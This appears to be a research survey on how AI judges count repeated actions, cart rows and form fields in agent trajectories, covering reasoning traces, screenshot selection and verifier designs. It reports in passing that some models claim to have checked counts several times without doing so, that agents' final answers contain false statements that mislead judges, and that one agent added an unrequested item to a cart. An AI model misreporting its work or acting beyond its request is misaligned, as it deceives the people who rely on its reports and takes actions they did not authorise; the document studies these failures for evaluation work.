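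The output limit explains little of this. In 16 pairs, the reasoning hit the 8,192-token limit, so the measured capacity was only a lower bound. Dai and Fan repeated those scans with four times the limit, and the median change over all 77 pairs rose from zero to one item. Ten of the 16 still did not reach a clear counting limit, and eight of these used all 32,768 tokens on sequences of roughly 40 to 100 items.

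Their explanation is that when items are identical, a model cannot tell which one a note refers to. After writing "that makes 37 so far", for example, it has to find the 38th "a", which looks exactly like the 37th and the 39th. The note records the total but not the place, so the model can only find its place by counting again. This would explain why written totals do not help here the way the theory of written steps suggests they should.

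A model's written reasoning often has little to do with its answer. Dai and Fan classified 697 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong answer or none. In 434 of them, the final number did not follow from the visible work. In 125, the model listed items and stopped at a round total, and in 96 it continued past the true end. In another 140, it kept rechecking until it ran out of tokens. One model miscounted 37 items after writing that it had "performed multiple checks to ensure the accuracy of this count", though its trace showed no counting. Some providers show only a summary of the reasoning, so the hidden part may contain more work. Even so, a judge's claim to have checked a total several times is weak evidence that it did.

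There is a difficulty with the explanation, however. Dai and Fan also asked two models to copy the sequence into a tool call. One had a counting capacity of 89 and copied up to 448 items exactly. In principle, it could have numbered each item as it copied it and so counted well past 89. The lack of landmarks is probably part of the problem, but models also seem to be bad at choosing and carrying out a procedure that would work. (Beyond its limit, one model left out blocks of items and the other duplicated them. This matters for a judge that copies a long log into a program, because the program may then give an exact count of the wrong list.)

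### Why reasoning helps when items have names

The same models do much better on long tasks in which each step is distinguishable. Claude Sonnet 5 could follow a chain of about 300 links such as "this word points to that word". It could also apply 320 additions and subtractions to a running total, the longest list that Dai and Fan tried. Each link or update has its own text, so the model can match a written value to the step it belongs to. Another test had models track four objects through a series of swaps. Reasoning increased the longest series they could handle in 12 of 13 models, by a median factor of 4.6. It increased counting capacity by a factor of only 1.07.

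Shan and colleagues show that written reasoning improves counting itself. They hid 1 to 20 records, each giving a different city's audit score, in essays of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked models how many records there were. They compared direct answers with reasoning in 12 groups, consisting of ten models that can do both and two pairs of closely related models. They used 30 different passages for each combination of count and length.

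The accuracy of direct answers fell quickly as the count rose, even in the shortest texts. At 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy across the 12 groups was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. Reasoning raised accuracy in every group, by 28 to 63 percentage points averaged over all counts and lengths. The results for five records show how text length affects both modes.

| Model | 1,000 tokens, direct | 1,000 tokens, reasoning | 20,000 tokens, direct | 20,000 tokens, reasoning |
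|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 73% | 97% | 17% | 70% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47% | 97% | 13% | 73% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 40% | 100% | 3% | 33% |

When the model reasons, it searches for records one at a time, so its misses compound like a judge's errors on separate fields. A curve that assumes independent misses, at a rate that depends on the length of the text, fits the median results well once it includes an allowance for failures that don't depend on the count. For Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, 73% accuracy on five records would mean that about 6% of searches fail at 20,000 tokens. At the same failure rate, the model would count twelve records correctly a little less than half the time, though this is an extrapolation from a small model.

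The model takes the total from the list it has written. Shan and colleagues kept the written reasoning fixed and erased the model's internal vectors for the original records just before it answered. Accuracy stayed at 97% for Qwen3-8B and 70% for Gemma-4-E4B. When they erased the vectors for the written list instead, accuracy fell to 1% and 15%. A record missing from the list is therefore unlikely to be counted. But a person or a program can check the list, which is impossible with a bare number.

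Models still failed when long lists and long texts were combined, including in tests of Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B on texts of up to 100,000 tokens. Some of these failures may be unfinished counts rather than miscounts, because the tests limited output to 4,096 tokens with reasoning and 64 without, and marked answers cut off by the limit as wrong. A higher limit can help a model that needs room to finish its list, but not one that has overlooked a record.

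### More items or more text?

A longer trajectory usually contains more relevant events and more text around them, and either could cause errors. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, tried to separate the two effects. They gave 16 models between 2 and 2,000 short items to classify and combine, for example by counting the positive film reviews. They used only items that every model had classified correctly when given each item alone, so a difficult item could not explain a wrong total.

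With fewer than 50 items, the average success rate was above 60% on every task except adding up the answers to arithmetic problems. All models got noticeably worse above 200 items, and none reached a 20% success rate at 2,000. Success correlated more strongly with the number of items (−0.61) than with the length of the text (−0.37). When Chen and colleagues held the number of items fixed, length had almost no correlation with success. Adding irrelevant sentences to each item, which raised its average length from 136 to 326 tokens, also had little effect on the results.

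Two differences may explain why this seems to conflict with the city records result, where the same five records became much harder to count in a longer text. Shan and colleagues made the text 20 times as long, while the padding only made it a little more than twice as long. The city records are also scattered through unrelated essays, so a model has to search for them, whereas a model that has to classify every review does not need to search for the reviews. Length probably matters most when a model must first find what it has to count. This is usually true of an agent's trajectory, because most steps are unrelated to any one quantity requirement.

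Misread items don't fully explain the wrong totals. In a version of the test where models had to write a label for each item before the total, some totals were wrong even though every label was right. Above 100 items, about a quarter to nearly half of all failures had both a wrong label and a wrong total. Models also rarely warned the user. They left out some of the items in 171 of 4,620 runs, and suggested splitting the work into batches in only 27 of those.

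*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether the difficulty lies in classifying the items or in combining them. Half of the benchmark consists of questions about how many short texts, such as reviews or text messages, in a long collection belong to a category, a user or a period. Most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. Bertsch and colleagues then wrote the correct category next to every text, which removed most of the classification work. The four models they tried improved by only 0.8 to 10.9 percentage points, so combining the items was the main difficulty.

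These scores are also generous as a measure of judging, because they give partial credit for near misses. An answer $\hat y$ to a numerical question earns $0.75^{|y-\hat y|}$ points, where $y$ is the true number. A model that counts eleven messages instead of twelve gets 0.75 points, but a judge that makes the same mistake may give the wrong verdict.

Many models failed to give an answer. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its output limit while still reasoning on 64% of these questions, and Gemini 3 Pro did so on 45%. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of them and got 53% of those right, while the older GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% right. More reasoning did not reliably help. A higher reasoning setting improved GPT-5 nano's scores on shorter inputs but made little difference above 64,000 tokens. Newer models may behave differently, but the designer of any model judge still has to decide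 what a missing answer means, because treating it as a rejection would wrongly reject some successful runs.

The other half of the benchmark is closer to an agent's log. It uses transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons and asks questions such as how often a character cast a certain spell. The correct answers come from statistics that fans recorded by hand. The players may talk about one spell for many turns, return to it later, or decide that an event did not happen after all. A judge faces the same problem of deciding what to count when an agent announces a message, tries to send it, gets an error and tries again. GPT-5 scored about 59% on single episodes, which average 55,000 tokens. A simple agent that used GPT-5 to search the transcript and could run code scored 16 points lower. Search works well when one passage can answer the question, but a count needs every relevant passage,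 and a search can miss some.

Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, distinguishes finding one fact from combining many. The paper's benchmark, RIKER, first creates a database of invented facts and then generates leases, sales reports and staff evaluations from it, so the correct answers are known exactly. Some questions concern a single document, such as the rent in one lease, while others require several, such as how many leases a landlord has. This second group also includes sums, comparisons and lists, so its scores don't measure counting alone.

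Qwen3-Next-80B answered 91% of the single-document questions correctly at 32,000 tokens and 89% at 200,000. On questions that combined documents, its score fell from 93% to 60%. A model can therefore do equally well on both kinds of question when inputs are short, but much worse on the second kind when they are long. Roig's shorter collection contains 110 documents and the longer one 637, so the benchmark cannot show whether the extra documents or the extra text caused the decline. Output length was again part of the problem, since the model hit its output limit on 13% of the questions that combined documents at 200,000 tokens. Hitting the limit is often a sign that a model has begun to repeat itself.

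### What a judge can expect

None of these experiments tested a judge on an agent's trajectory, so we can only infer how their results apply to one. A cart with fifteen different products resembles the city records. Each product has a name, so the judge can list the products, compare the list with the screenshots and correct it. Reasoning should help, especially if the record is short enough for the judge to find every product.

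Twelve identical clicks on an "Add" button are more like the string of a's. If the judge notes that it has seen seven clicks, the note doesn't show which click was the seventh, so more reasoning may not improve the count. Twelve is well below the median capacity of 50, and nearly every current model could count twelve bare a's. But the clicks in a trajectory have other actions between them, and mixed sequences caused errors at much lower counts. The judge may also have to do other work while counting. Claude Sonnet 5's capacity fell by a third when it also had to follow a chain of words, although most of the other tasks that Dai and Fan added had little effect.

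For the same requirement, whether the judge can tell the counted items apart depends on what the log records. The judge can list twelve suppliers by name if the log shows the recipient of each of the office manager's messages, but not if it shows only twelve identical clicks on "Send". Numbering the steps might be enough to fix this, since the judge could then go back to a particular click, such as "the click at step 41".

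## Counting items and filled fields on one screen and across several

A judge often sees cart pages and forms as screenshots, which may not show a total. The judge has to find and count the rows or filled fields in the image. If the page is longer than the screen, the judge also has to combine several screenshots.

### From pixels to a number

A vision-language model cuts a screenshot into small square patches. A vision encoder turns the patches into vectors, and each vector also carries some information about the area around its patch. Another component then converts the vectors into a form that the language model accepts alongside text. In Qwen3-VL, which Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, one vector covers a 32-by-32-pixel square. This process doesn't produce a list of rows or fields, so the language model has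 to work out from the vectors where one item ends and the next begins.

Many interface elements are smaller than the square of pixels that one vector represents. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) shrank the images they sent to Claude Sonnet 5.5 to at most 1.15 million pixels, and each of that model's vectors covers about 28 by 28 pixels. At that size, a 16-pixel checkbox from a 2,560 by 1,440 screenshot is about 9 pixels wide, so one vector has to represent the box, any tick inside it and part of the label. The checkbox can still be readable, as Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 could list nearly every shape in test images where each shape was less than one and a half times as wide as the area one vector covers.

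A more general problem is that many encoders learn to match images with captions, and the caption "notebooks on a desk" fits four notebooks as well as nine. *CountVideoBench* (Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that CLIP, the best-known encoder of this kind, fails to match images with captions of the form "a photo of N objects" even when N is small, and that the counts it predicts cluster around a few common numbers.

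An encoder may still separate the objects well enough for them to be counted, even when the model miscounts. Pang and colleagues trained a small model to count black stones in pictures of Go boards with up to 49 stones, and to count characters in text up to 99. The model counted perfectly within those limits, but its accuracy on pictures dropped to zero at 50 stones, although it had been trained on higher numbers in text. Pang and colleagues then fitted a linear probe to the encoder's vectors to predict whether each point on the board held a black stone. Adding up the probe's predictions gave the exact count on boards with as many as 120 stones.

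They conclude that the model perceives the quantity but fails to turn it into a number word. The probe is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the adding happens outside the model. It shows that the encoder marks each stone, but not that the model computes a total. Each stone was also the size of one patch, and cart rows rarely line up with patches that way. A second test is more convincing. For 50 to 99 stones, the model could tell whether a picture and a string of characters contained the same number of items more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In Qwen3-VL-32B, tested on smaller boards with up to 20 stones, the main failure was again in producing the number, though there was slightly more error in perception than in the first model.

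### Counting the list instead of asking for the total

Many models still miscount items in simple pictures. *Counting Circuits* (2026) reports that three popular models fell far short of human accuracy on images with one to ten dots, polygons or everyday objects. In *GroundCount* (2026), counting was the weakest task for models with up to four billion parameters, several of which answered only 64% to 75% of the questions correctly.

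The strongest models do much better, provided that one counts the items they list instead of relying on the counts they state. Shi and colleagues made 50 images, each with 121 to 200 small shapes of five kinds, and asked models to list every shape with its position and to state a count of each kind. For one image, GPT-6.1 listed all 173 shapes correctly and then stated counts that added up to 188. It wrote an exact list for 20 of the 50 images, and its stated counts were wrong for 19 of those 20. Sonnet 5.5 wrote 39 exact lists and stated wrong counts every time.

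A program can count the entries instead. The table compares this method with two ways of using the stated counts. Each figure is the average error per image, summed over the five kinds of shape.

| Model | Stated counts, one answer | Stated counts, median of three answers | List first, counted by a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35.0 | 34.6 | 0.4 |
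| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.7 | 45.2 | 52.8 |

Asking a model three times helps little because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Gemini's figures come from its lowest reasoning setting, where about 90% of its lists had defects such as entries without a shape name. At its default setting only 12% did, and the error fell to 24.5. Sonnet's result depends on a rule that treats "diamond" as a tilted square. Without that rule its error is 5.4, so a program that counts a judge's list must also recognize the names the judge might use.

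The stated total becomes less accurate as the list gets longer and more varied. For photographs with about 6 or 44 objects of a single kind, Shi and colleagues found no significant difference between counting the list and using the stated total, for either GPT-6.1 or Sonnet 5.5. With about 48 shapes of five kinds, counting the list reduced the error by 44% for GPT-6.1 and by 98.5% for Sonnet. A cart with several units of one product is closer to the photographs, while a form with text boxes, menus and checkboxes is closer to the mixed shapes.

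Counting a list accurately does not make up for items missing from it. On aerial photographs and on pages from financial reports, tenders and laws, the same two models listed only 68% to 88% of the objects, and having a program count the entries barely changed the error.

### Finding elements on interface screenshots

On interface screenshots, models list elements that are not there more often than they miss real ones. Shi and colleagues asked three models to draw a box around every element on 60 screens from the ScreenParse dataset. The models made between 13 and 16 errors per screen, including both false entries and missed elements. These figures overstate the error in a count, because a badly placed box adds one false entry and one missed element but leaves the total unchanged.

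Shi and colleagues tried asking each model three times and keeping only the elements that appeared in all three answers. They also worked out when deleting entries improves a list. If a program deletes $\Delta c$ entries, and this leaves $\Delta r$ real elements without an entry, the number of errors falls by

$$\Delta c - 2\,\Delta r.$$

Deleting ten entries, four of them real, removes six false entries but creates four omissions, so the list has two fewer errors. If six of the ten were real, it has two more. The three-answer rule significantly improved 9 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, including screens, and significantly worsened none. But a list with fewer errors does not always have a more accurate length, because false entries and omissions can cancel out in the count. Agreement among the three answers also doesn't prove that a list is complete, since a model may overlook the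 same field each time.

Locating an element is itself difficult. *GUI-Primitives* (2026) contains 994 instructions that identify an element by its relation to others, such as its place in a list. Each has a target and a similar alternative. The best of 19 models hit the target 32% of the time, and most predictions landed on neither element. For list positions, predictions that landed on one of the two elements were correct 82% to 90% of the time, so the models were better at interpreting the relation than at pointing to an element.

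Models locate targets on a screen more accurately when they see an enlarged view. Shi and colleagues had models click on a target in about 200 screenshots of professional software, first on the full image and then on an enlarged crop around the first click. The share of missed targets fell from 35.5% to 12.5% for Gemini 3.8 and from 20.4% to 11.2% for Sonnet 5.5. The task did not involve counting, but a judge that cannot locate a field reliably may also attach a value to the wrong field. Enlarging parts of a form before reading it seems a sensible precaution.

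### One list in four screenshots

Suppose a cart has 23 rows and the browser shows eight at a time. The agent takes four screenshots, scrolling down five rows between them.

| Screenshot | Rows shown | Shared with the previous screenshot | New rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | – | 8 |
| 2 | 6–13 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 11–18 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 16–23 | 3 | 5 |

Adding up the screens gives 32, and the last screen alone gives 8. There are three overlaps of three rows each, so the right answer is $32 - 9 = 23$. In general, if only neighbouring screenshots overlap, the number of rows is

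$$N = \sum_{i=1}^{k} n_i - \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} o_i,$$

where $n_i$ is the number of rows on screenshot $i$ and $o_i$ the number that it shares with the next one. The judge can read every row correctly and still get the total wrong by misjudging a single overlap. If the agent scrolls back to the top and takes a fifth screenshot, the formula fails, because that screenshot repeats rows from the first one, which is not its neighbour.

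Building one list of distinct rows is safer, but the judge then has to decide which rows are the same. Matching by name is the obvious method. If rows 4 and 20 both read "Notebook, A5, blue", perhaps because two departments ordered the same thing, this method merges them and gives a count of 22. Matching on price and quantity as well helps only if those differ between the two rows.

The order of the rows is a better clue. Rows 6, 7 and 8 end the first screenshot and begin the second, so a program can line up the two sequences and count rows 4 and 20 separately. This can also fail at the edge of the screen. If one screenshot shows rows 1 to 8, the next shows rows 9 to 16, and rows 8 and 9 look alike, the program treats them as the same row and counts 15 rows instead of 16.

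Knowing each item's position would settle most of these cases. Shi and colleagues cut one large image into overlapping crops. Because they know where each crop came from, they can give every item a position in the whole image. They drop an item only if its kind and position match one they already have. They never add up a model's totals for separate crops, since objects in the overlaps would count twice. Screenshots of a scrolling page lack shared coordinates unless the record includes how far the agent scrolled.

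Matching rows across screenshots cannot recover a row that never appeared in any of them. If the agent scrolls ten rows after the first screenshot, the judge might see rows 1–8, 11–18 and 16–23. It would then count 21 distinct rows and miss rows 9 and 10. The first two screenshots share no rows, which should make the judge suspect a gap but does not prove one, since rows 1–8 followed by rows 9–16 would share none either. The judge also needs some sign that it has seen both ends of the list, such as the position of the scrollbar.

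A collapsed section is harder to notice because the rows above and below it line up. Its heading may include a number, as in "Saved for later (6)", but the judge still has to decide whether those six items belong in the count.

The page can also change between screenshots. If the agent deletes row 2 after the second of the four screenshots, the images together may still show 23 distinct rows, although the cart now has 22. If the website re-sorts the list, some rows may appear twice and others never. The judge has to work out which state of the list each screenshot shows before it combines them.

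### What video studies measured

The closest measurements come from video, where a model also has to combine several images without counting anything twice. Chapus and colleagues made 2,600 five-second videos in which a turning camera films 5 to 50 motionless cubes or spheres, all of one shape and colour. Sixteen models received ten frames from each video and had to count the objects in it. In 83% of the videos, at least one object left the picture.

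Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 27.6% of its answers exactly right, and GPT-5.4 reached 25.7%. On a sample of 104 videos, people who saw the same ten frames averaged 90.8%, compared with 26.9% for the best models. GPT-5.4 was right 95% of the time with 5 objects but only 7% of the time with 20. Most of its errors were small, with 70.5% of its answers within 10% of the true number.

Combining the frames is probably not the main difficulty here. On average, only about three objects per video left the picture, so a single frame usually contained nearly all the objects. The scores also depend on the total each model gave, and on still images GPT-6.1 and Sonnet 5.5 often gave wrong totals even when they listed every shape correctly.

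Accuracy at a single number can be misleading. LLaVA-Video-7B was right for 95% of the videos with 20 objects and 94% of those with 50, but it never answered 40, and five numbers made up 80% of its answers. A test that used only lists of 20 and 50 rows would make this model look excellent at counting.

*RepProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) tests how well models count repeated actions, which are closer to an agent's repeated messages. Its 42,233 clips each show 1 to 20 repetitions of a physical exercise or a simple animated change, such as a flashing disc. The best general-purpose model, Cosmos-Reason2-8B, was within one of the correct count on 62.1% of exercise clips with 1 to 6 repetitions, but on only 22.2% of those with 14 to 20. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 62.9% to 4.9%. ESCounts, a model built to count repetitions, scored 65.6% on the longest series.

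Part of the decline comes from giving the model too few images. With 20 repetitions, Cosmos-Reason2's average error was 14.0 when it saw one frame per repetition and 4.6 when it saw eight. Even with eight frames per repetition, the model had more trouble counting 20 repetitions than five, where its average error was 2.5.

Khoshnoodi and Bargal then looked for the count inside the models by fitting a linear probe to the last layer, at the position from which the model begins its answer. For 14 to 20 exercise repetitions, the probe's average error was 2.8 for Cosmos-Reason2, compared with 6.4 for the model's own answers, and 3.5 for Qwen3-VL, compared with 13.4. Clip length did not explain the difference, because on the animations, which all last four seconds, the probe's average error was about 0.6 over the whole range of counts, compared with nearly 8 for the models' answers. Those answers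 clustered around a few numbers. Khoshnoodi and Bargal conclude that the count is present in the models but that they fail to report it.

That conclusion may be too strong for the animations. The models saw only 16 frames of each, which cannot show 20 separate flashes, but the probe was still within one of the right number on more than 90% of the clips with 14 to 20 changes. It may recognise a pattern that the sampling produces at each count, rather than read a tally the model kept. This objection applies less to the exercise results for Cosmos-Reason2, which typically saw 57 frames, but there the probe came within one on only 45.6% of the longest series. A model that reported everything the probe finds would still miscount often.

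*VidNum* (Cui, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used 1,167 four-choice questions about ordinary online videos. With 48 frames per video, the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 59.8%, while people scored 98.2%. Guessing gives 25%, so 59.8% is the score expected from knowing about 46% of the answers and guessing the rest. Models scored on average 5.5 percentage points lower on questions where they first had to work out which things to count, for instance from a condition or a time limit, than on the others. Asking for written reasoning corrected some answers but made others wrong, and GPT-5.5's overall score barely changed.

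*Diagnosing Long-Video Quantitative Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs via Enumeration and Counting* (Tsuchiya, Miyanishi and colleagues, 2026) presents EC-Bench, which uses the longest videos. It has 1,699 questions about 152 videos, each more than 30 minutes long. Roughly half the questions ask for a number and the rest for a list. On the number questions, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 23.7% of the time, and people were right 83.0% of the time. Accuracy fell sharply as the evidence was spread over more places in the video, and several models scored close to zero when it was spread over many.

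Some of this evidence never reached the models. The commercial ones received 128 frames and a transcript of the speech. For a video of average length, that is one frame every 27 seconds, so a typical piece of evidence, which lasts about 17 seconds, has roughly a 64% chance of appearing in at least one frame. Missing evidence may also be why asking for a list first raised accuracy so little, from 20.0% to 21.2% for GPT-4o and from 20.5% to 22.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When asked for lists, GPT-5 found only 58% of the right items. More frames helped Gemini 2.5 Flash up to a point, after which its accuracy declined, so Tsuchiya and colleagues do not consider more frames a sufficient remedy.

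A judge of screenshots has some advantages over these models. Cart rows usually have readable names, while identical purple cubes differ only in position. An agent often takes a screenshot after each action rather than at fixed intervals, and the log records what the agent did in between. But two successive screenshots may show entirely different pages, whereas neighbouring video frames share most of their content. Some judges also see only a few of the screenshots.

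Li, Ding and Li (2026), in *Counting Beyond Frames*, point out that sampled video frames can skip whole repetitions of a movement without showing how many were missed. They recover the missing movement from data that video files store for compression, which raised one model's accuracy on a benchmark's counting questions from 23.0% to 57.5%. Screenshots lack this data. If a contact form clears itself between two screenshots, the screenshots may look the same whether the agent sent one message or two.

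### When a form is complete

Suppose the first screenshot of the delivery form shows nine of its fourteen fields, and the other five are further down the page. If no later screenshot shows those five, the judge has no basis for accepting them. The number of fields may also change as the agent works. Choosing "business address" might add a field for the company name, so a judge that counted the fields on the empty form would look for one too few.

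A field that looks filled may hold the wrong value or none at all. The country menu on a shipping form may already read "United States" when the page opens, and a judge that looks only for blanks will accept it even if the parcel is going to Canada. Pale example text, such as "Jane Smith" in a name box, can make an empty field look filled. Comparing each field with the value the user gave is safer than checking only whether it contains something. A screenshot from before the agent began typing also helps, because it shows the default values and example text.

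Sometimes an agent types text that the form does not register. If the cursor was outside the postcode box, the log shows the typing but the box stays empty, which a later screenshot would reveal. The problem is harder to notice when the text is visible but the form has not accepted it. Some address boxes store a value only after the user picks a suggestion from a menu, so "Springfield" can appear in the box while the field still counts as empty. An error message may appear when the agent submits the form, but the judge can use it only if a later screenshot shows it.

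An agent can fill in every field correctly and still fail the task by not saving the form. *GUI-PRA* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "completion illusion" when a model gives a high score to an agent that has filled in a form but never pressed "Save". A screenshot of fourteen correct fields doesn't show whether the form was saved. A confirmation page after the click is better evidence, and the application's stored record is better still. But in one of the paper's test tasks, the agent must fill in a new contact and leave it unsaved, so pressing "Save" would fail the task.

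### Requiring that every item has been seen

Xiong and colleagues built GUI-PRA to check such conditions. It is a process reward model, which scores an agent's proposed actions during the run instead of judging the finished trajectory. To prepare it, they had a language model write general rules from 50 successful and 50 failed runs, and ended up with 64. One rule is that an agent may submit a form only after completing every mandatory field.

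At each step, the agent proposes eight actions. GUI-PRA selects the rules that seem most relevant and turns them into checks for the current screen, such as whether the name and phone fields contain text. It can then call tools that list the screen's elements, locate one of them or enlarge a region. It stops when it has enough evidence or reaches a limit. The agent carries out the action with the highest score.

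In one test task, the agent must count the to-do items in a notes app. It tended to stop after seeing part of the list, so its total left out items below the visible area or inside collapsed sections. GUI-PRA required the agent to have observed every relevant item, and inspected the list before allowing the agent to finish. This addresses the right weakness, since even a perfect count of the visible items would have been wrong.

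On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks in phone apps, Qwen3-VL-8B completed 47.6% of tasks by itself, 49.6% with an ordinary process reward model, and 54.7% with GUI-PRA. Removing GUI-PRA's rules lowered the rate to 51.7%, and removing its tools lowered it to 50.0%, so both parts contributed. Averaging three scores per action from the ordinary model gave only 48.3%, so extra computation alone does not explain the improvement.

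These success rates cover all kinds of phone tasks, and the to-do list is only one example, so the rates do not measure how often the criterion catches an incomplete count. Nearly all of the gain came from easy tasks, and success on hard tasks did not improve. Xiong and colleagues explain that GUI-PRA can only choose among the actions the agent proposes, so it cannot help when none of them is right. The checks also added an average of 6.7 seconds to each step.

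Tools can mislead GUI-PRA too. When a tool returned no result, GUI-PRA could try another. But in one run a tool repeatedly identified the Google Lens shortcut as the camera, and the agent went back and forth between the home screen and the wrong app until the task failed. If a tool missed a row without any sign of failure, the error would be just as hard to detect, and the criterion that every item has been observed would appear to be met.

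A judge that receives a finished trajectory can use the same criterion but has fewer ways to act on it. During a run, GUI-PRA can favour a swipe that brings the rest of the list into view. A judge working after the run can enlarge the screenshots it has, but it cannot scroll. If the screenshots stop at row 18, it can conclude only that the list has at least 18 rows.

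## How judges select screenshots, and what selection does to a count

A judge may receive only a few of the screenshots that a count depends on, even when the trajectory contains them all. When Xue, Qi and colleagues tested web agents for *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), OpenAI's Operator often produced more than 100 screenshots in a run. *EVIDENT* (2026), which examines whether evidence supports an agent's final answer, explains that reading all the screenshots together requires shrinking them, which loses small details, while reading a few at a time loses the context of the run. Many designs therefore select some screenshots or replace them with text, and a count can go wrong at that stage, before the judge starts counting.

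### WebVoyager: the end of the run

The simplest rule is to keep the last $k$ screenshots, where $k$ is a setting. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4V, a vision-language model, as its judge. The judge received the task, the agent's final answer and the last $k$ screenshots, but not the list of actions, and decided whether the agent had completed the task. In 85.3% of cases, its verdict matched that of people who had seen every screenshot and action. But the agent could take at most 15 steps, so even a modest $k$ covered most of a run.

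The version that Rosset and colleagues tested reads every screenshot, or only the last 30 if there are more than 30. If the office manager's agent needs six steps for each of the twelve suppliers, the run has 72 steps, and the last 30 screenshots cover only five suppliers. The judge has to rely on the agent's own account for the other seven.

What an agent says in its final answer is often unreliable. Xue and colleagues found that false statements in final answers frequently led this judge to accept failed runs. One agent, asked for cars on sale near Kentwood, Michigan, listed cars in Wisconsin and California as if they met the request.

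### WebJudge: a relevance score for each screenshot

Xue and colleagues designed WebJudge to keep important screenshots from anywhere in the run. It works in three stages:

1. A model reads the task and lists its key points, using only requirements that the task states explicitly.
2. The model looks at each screenshot separately, describes it, and scores its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps every screenshot with a score of at least 3.
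3. The model receives the task, the key points, the selected screenshots with notes on them, and the agent's full list of actions, and returns success or failure.

WebJudge leaves out the agent's final answer because of the false statements such answers contain. Its paper sets no maximum number of screenshots. (Later descriptions conflict. Rosset and colleagues give a limit of five in one place and of roughly 30 to 50 in another, so it is worth checking which limit a particular implementation uses.)

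A threshold suits counting better than a fixed number of screenshots, because all twelve confirmation pages can pass it. But a complete count requires every one of them to pass. If the model gives a confirmation page a score of 3 or more 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, the probability that all twelve pass is $0.95^{12} \approx 0.54$. The model scores each page separately, so it cannot detect that it kept eleven similar pages and dropped the twelfth.

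The instructions for the last stage are strict about numbers in search filters. For example, an agent fails if it filters for "2+ beds" when the user wants exactly two. The instructions contain no similar rule for repeated actions.

Across 300 tasks and six agents, WebJudge agreed with people 85.7% of the time when it used OpenAI's o4-mini. With the same model, WebVoyager's judge reached 78.7%, and a judge that received only the final screenshot reached 79.5%. The two older designs did much worse as Operator's runs got longer, while WebJudge's agreement stayed fairly high up to 80 steps.

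Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, found that WebJudge's accuracy was less stable on their set of online shopping runs. It fell from 92.9% for runs of fewer than ten steps to 75.0% for runs of 50 to 80 steps. Only 18.2% of those long runs were successful, so a program that rejected every one would have been about 82% accurate. The two studies used different tasks and agents, which may explain the difference, but WebJudge's good results on Operator's long runs don't extend to all long runs.

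### The Universal Verifier: a score for every screenshot and criterion

WebJudge gives each screenshot one score for the whole task. The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built at Microsoft, scores each screenshot separately for each part of the task. It first writes a rubric from the task alone, so that the agent's behaviour cannot influence the criteria. A model then compares every screenshot with every criterion to produce a table $R$, in which $R_{ij}$ is the relevance of screenshot $i$ to criterion $j$.

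For each criterion, the verifier keeps the $k$ highest-scoring screenshots, choosing the later one in a tie. Once a criterion has a screenshot that scores above 7, on a scale that appears to run from 0 to 10, the verifier can also ignore earlier screenshots that score below 5. It then examines the remaining screenshots and writes down what each one shows about the criterion.

In a typical run that Rosset and colleagues describe, with 47 screenshots, three criteria and $k = 5$, the verifier examined ten different screenshots closely. The total can be less than fifteen because one screenshot may be selected for several criteria. The whole procedure took 65 model calls.

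The verifier scores the rubric twice, first using only the text of the agent's actions and then using the screenshots as well. A disagreement between the two passes suggests that the agent claimed something that did not happen. The verifier next checks for side effects the user did not request. In one run, the user asked only for a comparison of shipping options for a coolant sensor, and the verifier found that the agent had put the sensor in the cart. The verifier then decides separately whether the user's goal was met, and this verdict is the one that matters for a quantity requirement.

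### Twelve confirmations and five places

Say that each supplier's website shows its own confirmation page, that the rubric has one criterion for all twelve messages, and that $k = 5$. The verifier can then examine at most five of the twelve confirmations. More generally, if no screenshot shows more than $c$ of the relevant items, the number of items the judge can see is at most

$$k \times c.$$

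Selection can hide an error in a count. Suppose an agent messages all twelve suppliers in one run and misses the third in another. If the five selected screenshots show five confirmations in both cases, a judge that relies on them alone cannot tell the runs apart and will accept both with the same probability, say $a$. Its false positive rate on such runs is then $a$ and its false negative rate is $1 - a$, so the two always add up to 100%, as they do for a judge that tosses a coin. A stricter prompt reduces false positives only by increasing false negatives. Taking the majority of several verdicts does not help either, because every verdict rests on the same five screenshots.

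This argument is inferred from the design, and none of these papers measured the effect. The real verifier also has the list of actions, which may let it count the attempts. But its rules give screenshots precedence over the agent's claims, so it may treat the seven messages it cannot see as unsupported and reject a successful run. The two scoring passes could make this worse, because the text would describe twelve messages while the screenshots confirmed only five, and the verifier uses that kind of disagreement to detect false claims. It could not tell a message the agent never sent from one whose confirmation it had filtered out.

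A single page that shows the total removes the problem. If the agent opens a "Sent" folder that lists twelve messages, $c$ is 12 and one screenshot is enough. How much a screenshot shows also depends on the agent. Two of the agents that Xue and colleagues tested captured the full length of a page, while others captured only the visible part. A full-length image could show all 23 rows of the cart in the earlier example.

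A rubric with a separate criterion for each supplier can also solve the problem, because each criterion gets its own five places and all twelve confirmations can reach the judge. This works when the office manager names the suppliers in the request, but not for "message every supplier on our list", because the verifier writes the rubric before it sees any screenshot of the list.

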